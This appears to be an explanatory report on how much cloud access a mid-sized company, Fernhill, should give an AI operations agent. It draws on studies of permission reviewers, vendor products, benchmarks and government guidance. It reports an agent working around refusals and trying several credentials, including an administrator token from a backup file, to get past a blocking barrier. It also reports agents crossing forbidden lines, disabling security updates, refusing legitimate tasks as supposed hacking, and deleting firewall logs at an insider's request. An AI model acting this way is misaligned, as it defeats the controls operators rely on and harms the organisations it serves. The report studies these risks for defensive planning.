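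LLM-based permission reviewers do much worse when the user's request leaves out an important limit. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that they may delete only their own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. In such tests, the reviewers in Claude Code, Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex approved 54%, 80% and 93%, respectively, of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization.

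Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that neither the request nor the tools' results had stated. The agent and the reviewer both lacked that rule, so they made the same mistake, and a stronger reviewer didn't reliably help. When the researchers added the missing limits to the request, the reviewers missed 8–26% of those 132 actions, down from 67–92%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the miss rates don't describe everyday use. But Fernhill may benefit more from stating a limit in the request, such as "only databases whose names begin with test", than from buying a stronger reviewer.

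A reviewer is also less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes if it has different information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a report of what the command did. This helps because the same build command might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. On one benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with this system, compared with at least 14.8% with six existing systems. When the harm was hidden inside a tool, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. The system can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't test deleting a cloud database. The nearest equivalent for that is a Terraform plan.

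An agent may look for a way around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee says they refused several requests and the agent carried on using another approach. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that a barrier blocked an agent's operation seven times. The agent tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and then disclosed this in its final message. The barrier held because it blocked the operation whatever credential the agent used.

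### How much do checks and backups help?

Suppose Fernhill's agent makes 10,000 changes a year, about 27 a night, and each has a one in 50,000 chance of causing a disaster such as the loss of the customer database. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance per change and N is the number of changes, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which comes to about 18%. A check that catches 90% of disastrous changes reduces p to one in 500,000, and the chance for the year falls to about 2%.

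A second check that also catches 90% would reduce the chance to 0.2%, but only if the two checks fail independently. If they share some errors, and the second catches only half of what the first misses, the chance is still about 1%.

Backups reduce the loss from a disaster but don't make one less likely. Suppose a disaster costs Fernhill $500,000 if the data is gone and $20,000 if the company can restore it. With no check, Fernhill would average 0.2 disasters a year.

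| Safeguards | Chance of a disaster in a year | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | $100,000 |
| A check that catches 90% | 2% | $10,000 |
| Backups that always work | 18% | $4,000 |
| Backups that fail one time in ten | 18% | $13,600 |
| The check and backups that always work | 2% | $400 |

In this example, working backups reduce the average loss more than the check does, but they lose that advantage if one restoration in ten fails. Restore drills are therefore worthwhile. The check is more valuable against harm that backups can't reverse, such as publishing patients' messages.

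The calculation assumes, unrealistically, that every change is equally risky and independent of the others. Restarting a server is much safer than editing the database's settings, and one bad state file can make a whole series of changes dangerous.

Nobody knows the real value of p. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of sessions with its automatic reviewer and 6.3% of manually approved ones, but it examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents with neutral instructions and no barrier crossed a forbidden line in 4 of 60 runs, but that rate depends as much on the test's tasks and rules as on the agents.

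Fernhill can't easily measure its own rate either. To be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 50,000 causes a disaster, it would need about 150,000 changes in a row without one. At 10,000 a year, that would take 15 years, and the company would probably have replaced the model many times by then.

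## How much cloud access should agents be given?

Fernhill has to decide how much access to give its operations agent without being able to measure how often the agent will cause a disaster. The advice conflicts. Government security agencies recommend keeping agents away from important systems, while cloud providers sell agents that investigate and repair those systems.

### The official advice

In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They say to use agents only for low-risk tasks. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, such as dropping a process that has little value.

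The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

| Risk | Meaning | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then approves payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The set-up contains a weakness from the start | An agent relies on permissions it checked only at start-up |
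| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents share a payment decision, and the logs don't show which one went wrong |

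The agencies say that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. In the procurement example, the attacker's payments appear in the logs under a trusted agent's name, which delays detection. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, issuing credentials for powerful actions only when the agent needs them, and checking permission on every request. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

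They also want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. This seems to conflict with their advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, because an agent limited to those tasks wouldn't need to reset anything important. Perhaps the agencies expect companies to give agents riskier tasks than advised. They recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards and testing methods mature. For Fernhill, that means choosing a repair it can undo, even when an irreversible one would be faster.

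### What the cloud providers sell

AWS DevOps Agent investigates faults in a customer's AWS accounts. Until August 2026 it couldn't change anything. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes its new ability to make changes, which is off by default. To use it, the customer has to register a role for changes and then switch the feature on. A person must approve every change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources.

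Some requests fail even with approval. The agent won't delete resources, alter a permission boundary or assign a role to a service. The ban on assigning roles prevents an agent from escalating its access by creating a job that runs under a more powerful role. AWS also limits the agent to a list of supported operations. Takayama broke a demonstration application in two ways, and the agent proposed a repair for each. It restored a missing network route after Takayama approved the change, but it couldn't restore a missing firewall rule because that operation wasn't on the list.

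AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made policy for the role behind these changes, allows almost every action in the account, apart from those of nine services that mostly manage identities and accounts. AWS calls the role a ceiling and says the agent never operates at it. But only AWS's own software keeps the agent below that ceiling, and if that software failed, the role would allow the agent to delete Fernhill's database. Fernhill should write a narrower policy for the role, so that the agent's access is limited even if AWS's software fails.

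Microsoft's equivalent is Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live systems running. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two levels of access. At the Reader level, the agent can view resources, logs and measurements. The Privileged level adds roles that let the agent change resources of the types found in the groups the customer selects. Microsoft says the agent can run any command that Azure's command-line tool offers, so its permissions determine what it can do.

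The name "Reader" is slightly misleading, because at both levels the agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings throughout an Azure subscription (roughly equivalent to an AWS account). An agent that misjudged a fault could therefore close the alert that would have woken an engineer. A Reader agent can also ask an administrator to let it use their permissions. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, it can then use them for every operation until the task ends, so the administrator may be agreeing to much more than one restart.

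A separate setting controls approval. In Review mode, according to Microsoft, the agent asks before it changes Azure infrastructure, though it can send emails and post messages without asking. In Autonomous mode, it acts first and reports afterwards. New agents start in Review mode, but in Microsoft's documentation from mid-2026, incident response plans default to Autonomous. The same page recommends Review for production incidents. A customer who chose the Privileged level and left the other settings alone could therefore get an agent that repairs live systems without asking. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent*, an announcement from November, says administrators decide whether each action is allowed, needs approval or is blocked.

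AWS's product follows the agencies' advice more closely because nobody can switch off its approval requirements or its ban on deletion. Azure's product can be just as restricted, but the customer has to realize that the settings matter.

### How well do agents do the work?

Microsoft reports that Azure SRE Agent handled more than 35,000 incidents inside the company in nine months. It says containing an incident in one service took three minutes, compared with an average of 40.5 hours when people worked alone. FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026), a Japanese analysis of these figures, points out that Microsoft doesn't define "handled autonomously" or say whether the two times cover the same kinds of incident. If the agent mostly gets simple faults, the comparison would look impressive even if the agent saved little time. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*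 (2026) finds a similar gap in the evidence for open-source tools, whose makers rarely compare results with the language model on and off.

Benchmarks avoid this problem by creating the faults themselves. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes how AIOpsLab, an early example, sets up an application on a Kubernetes cluster, simulates its users and introduces a fault such as an incorrect setting. The agent then has to detect, diagnose and repair the fault. ITBench does much the same for operations work and also covers other IT tasks.

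In both of these, an agent can pass while doing damage elsewhere. If it fixed a permission error by making every program an administrator, the services would start and the alert would clear. Later benchmarks are stricter, as a comparison by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, shows:

| Benchmark | Live tasks | When a repair counts as successful | Harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
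| AIOpsLab | 48 | Every service is running | Not checked |
| ITBench | 42 in operations | The alert has cleared | Not checked |
| SREGym | 90 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | Only if they make the system unhealthy |
| InfraBench | 12 | The system also works under load and after a restart | Partly checked |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | The system works under load and the repair lasts | Checked, and they fail the task |

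*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) added hardware and operating system faults, along with harmless disturbances that might mislead the agent. Agents repaired 40.4% to 78.5% of the problems, depending on the agent and model. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures show how agents performed in spring 2026. *InfraBench* (2026) added monitoring for risky actions and side effects.

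The newest score comes from Incident-Arena, published in October, in which Fu and colleagues injected faults into working copies of an online shop, a business-management system and a chat service. An agent had an hour and limited permissions for each task. To pass, it had to restore normal service, leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted scope. Its repair also had to hold after a restart or a repeat of the original trigger.

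The best of ten combinations of model and software passed 64.3% of the time. The failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and unsafe changes. The test had only 20 tasks, so the success rate on similar problems could plausibly be up to about 20 percentage points higher or lower. Some models also refused tasks they misclassified as hacking, and these refusals counted as failures if three retries didn't help. Even so, a success rate near two-thirds is too low for unsupervised repairs where a failure could be expensive.

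A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a valid repair either. Fu and colleagues cite one study in which 39.5–62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair. Some correct diagnoses may also be partly luck. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) lets agents investigate 754 recorded faults without changing anything. According to Fu and colleagues, one result was 76% accuracy in finding the cause, but the agents gathered complete evidence only about half as often.

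Every Incident-Arena task contains a real fault, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent leaves a healthy system alone. This matters for Fernhill because nothing there is broken on most nights, and an agent that misread a graph would be repairing a working system.

### The arguments for and against more access

People selling these agents usually cite speed first. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), a NeuBird AI executive says some customers were getting millions of alerts a day while the teams handling them stayed the same size or shrank. Fernhill has a smaller version of this problem, because a server that crashes at two in the morning may stay down until an engineer wakes up.

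Much of the delay in an incident comes from finding the cause, which requires only read access. Microsoft's November announcement describes an invented incident in which two agents trace a fault to a recent change, an engineer approves undoing it, and service recovers 14 minutes after the alert. The example is marketing, but approval doesn't seem to cause much of the delay when an engineer is awake. When nobody is awake, letting the agent restart a server is better than leaving the server down.

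Two Microsoft engineers argue instead, in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026), that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". People who approve requests all day also stop reading them, so the approvals may add little safety. The engineers would keep human review for irreversible, high-consequence actions and let agents take more of the other actions without approval. They assume the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, and they want the controls kept out of its reach.

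*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes one such control, AWS Greenlight, a preview service announced on 1 December. Customers write rules for an agent, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agent can't break them. This should be more reliable than testing a sample of situations, but the proof covers only the rules as written. For example, Fernhill could prove that its agent always leaves at least four booking servers running and still lose bookings on a Monday that needs six servers.

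Tired engineers make mistakes, but that is a reason to give agents more access only if agents make fewer mistakes at the same job. In the closest comparison that Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of database faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. Current models may well do better, but it is up to vendors to show that they do.

The argument about attackers is harder to answer. If criminals use AI to exploit newly published flaws within hours, a company that takes a week to install a patch is exposed for most of that week. The NeuBird executive claims that an agent can cut that time to seconds at one very large technology company. But speed doesn't require broad access. An agent can install tested patches through a deployment program without being able to change anything else. By contrast, the patching agent in one of the agencies' scenarios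 can write to the whole file system. When an insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it does both.

The strongest reason to restrict access is that a severe loss may be too rare to show up in any trial. Supporters of broader access reply that backups and deletion delays make most losses recoverable. These measures can help restore a deleted server, but they can't undo a leak. Supporters also point out that newer models resist planted instructions much better, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

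Giving an agent a separate identity and keeping protected logs would solve the technical part of accountability, but people would still have to decide who should pay for the damage.

Most of the arguments for more and less access concern different actions. The case for more access is strongest for urgent, common repairs such as restarting a server, while the case for less is strongest for deleting data, changing permissions and sending information outside the organization. Fernhill can accept both by setting access separately for each kind of action.

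### Access in steps

The Five Eyes agencies recommend starting an agent with little autonomy and increasing it gradually. A company could use four levels:

| Level | Example at Fernhill | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Find out why bookings are failing | Several weeks of diagnoses that engineers confirm, including on nights when nothing is wrong |
| Propose | Suggest more memory for the booking servers and wait for approval | Many sound proposals of the same kind, a rehearsed way to undo the change, and tests with false entries planted in the logs |
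| Act on reversible matters | Restart a server, or resize the service within fixed limits | A calculation showing that Fernhill could afford to lose everything the agent can reach |
| Act freely | Create and delete anything in a test account that has no patients' data | None, since this is the highest level |

Even the lowest level of access has risks, because an agent that can read patients' names can leak them. Undoing an action also may not undo its harm. Fernhill can add a server back in minutes, but it can't recover the bookings that failed in the meantime. A useful rule is to call an action reversible only if Fernhill has practised undoing it and can tolerate the harm it causes before it is undone.

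The amount of evidence can be calculated. Suppose the agent makes n proposals of one kind and the engineers find nothing wrong with any of them. If the proposals are independent and conditions stay the same, Fernhill can be 95% confident that the true share of bad proposals is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n when n is large. Microsoft suggests two to four weeks in Review mode before letting the agent handle familiar patterns alone. If Fernhill's agent proposes 27 changes a night, four weeks gives 756 proposals and an upper limit of about 0.4%. That is good enough for restarts, since 0.4% of 10,000 a year would be 40 unnecessary ones.

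But if only ten of the 756 proposals were for resizing the service, the limit for resizing is 26%. Fernhill should therefore count proposals of each kind instead of weeks. The count is reliable only if the engineers review the proposals well, and it should start again when the company changes the model. After a serious mistake, the agent should go back down a level, as the agencies advise.

No realistic trial would be long enough to justify letting the agent act freely on the customer database. However good the agent's record is, the top level suits only environments where the worst outcome would do little harm. In production, Fernhill could let its agent restart and resize the booking service, have it propose changes to settings, and give it no way to delete data or change roles. Restarting one of eight servers seems low-risk enough to fit the agencies' advice.

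### Who is responsible for what?

No single company can make an agent safe. The model's developer can train it to resist manipulation and publish how it behaves under pressure. The cloud provider decides how tightly an access token's permissions can be limited, whether a deletion takes effect at once and which settings are the defaults. The *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent to work, chooses its tasks and permissions and keeps the backups. Open-source developers also affect safety, because many agents run on their frameworks and tools.

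The PocketOS accident involved mistakes by the model, the cloud platform and the deployer. Better work by any one of them could have prevented the loss or made it trivial. Shared responsibility makes it easy for each party to blame the others. If an Azure customer loses data because an incident plan was in Autonomous mode by default, Microsoft can say the customer ignored its recommendation, and the customer can blame Microsoft for the default.

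The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. As a company of forty people, Fernhill has little power to negotiate terms with AWS, so its main protection is its own configuration. It should still name one engineer who decides what the agent may do and can switch it off.

Official standards don't yet help much with these decisions. NIST's January draft concerns predictive AI, and its planned controls for organisations that use agents were still only an outline in October. Methods for limiting one agent are also more mature than those for several agents working together, a feature that Microsoft began offering in preview in November. Fernhill can avoid that problem for now by running its operations agent alone.
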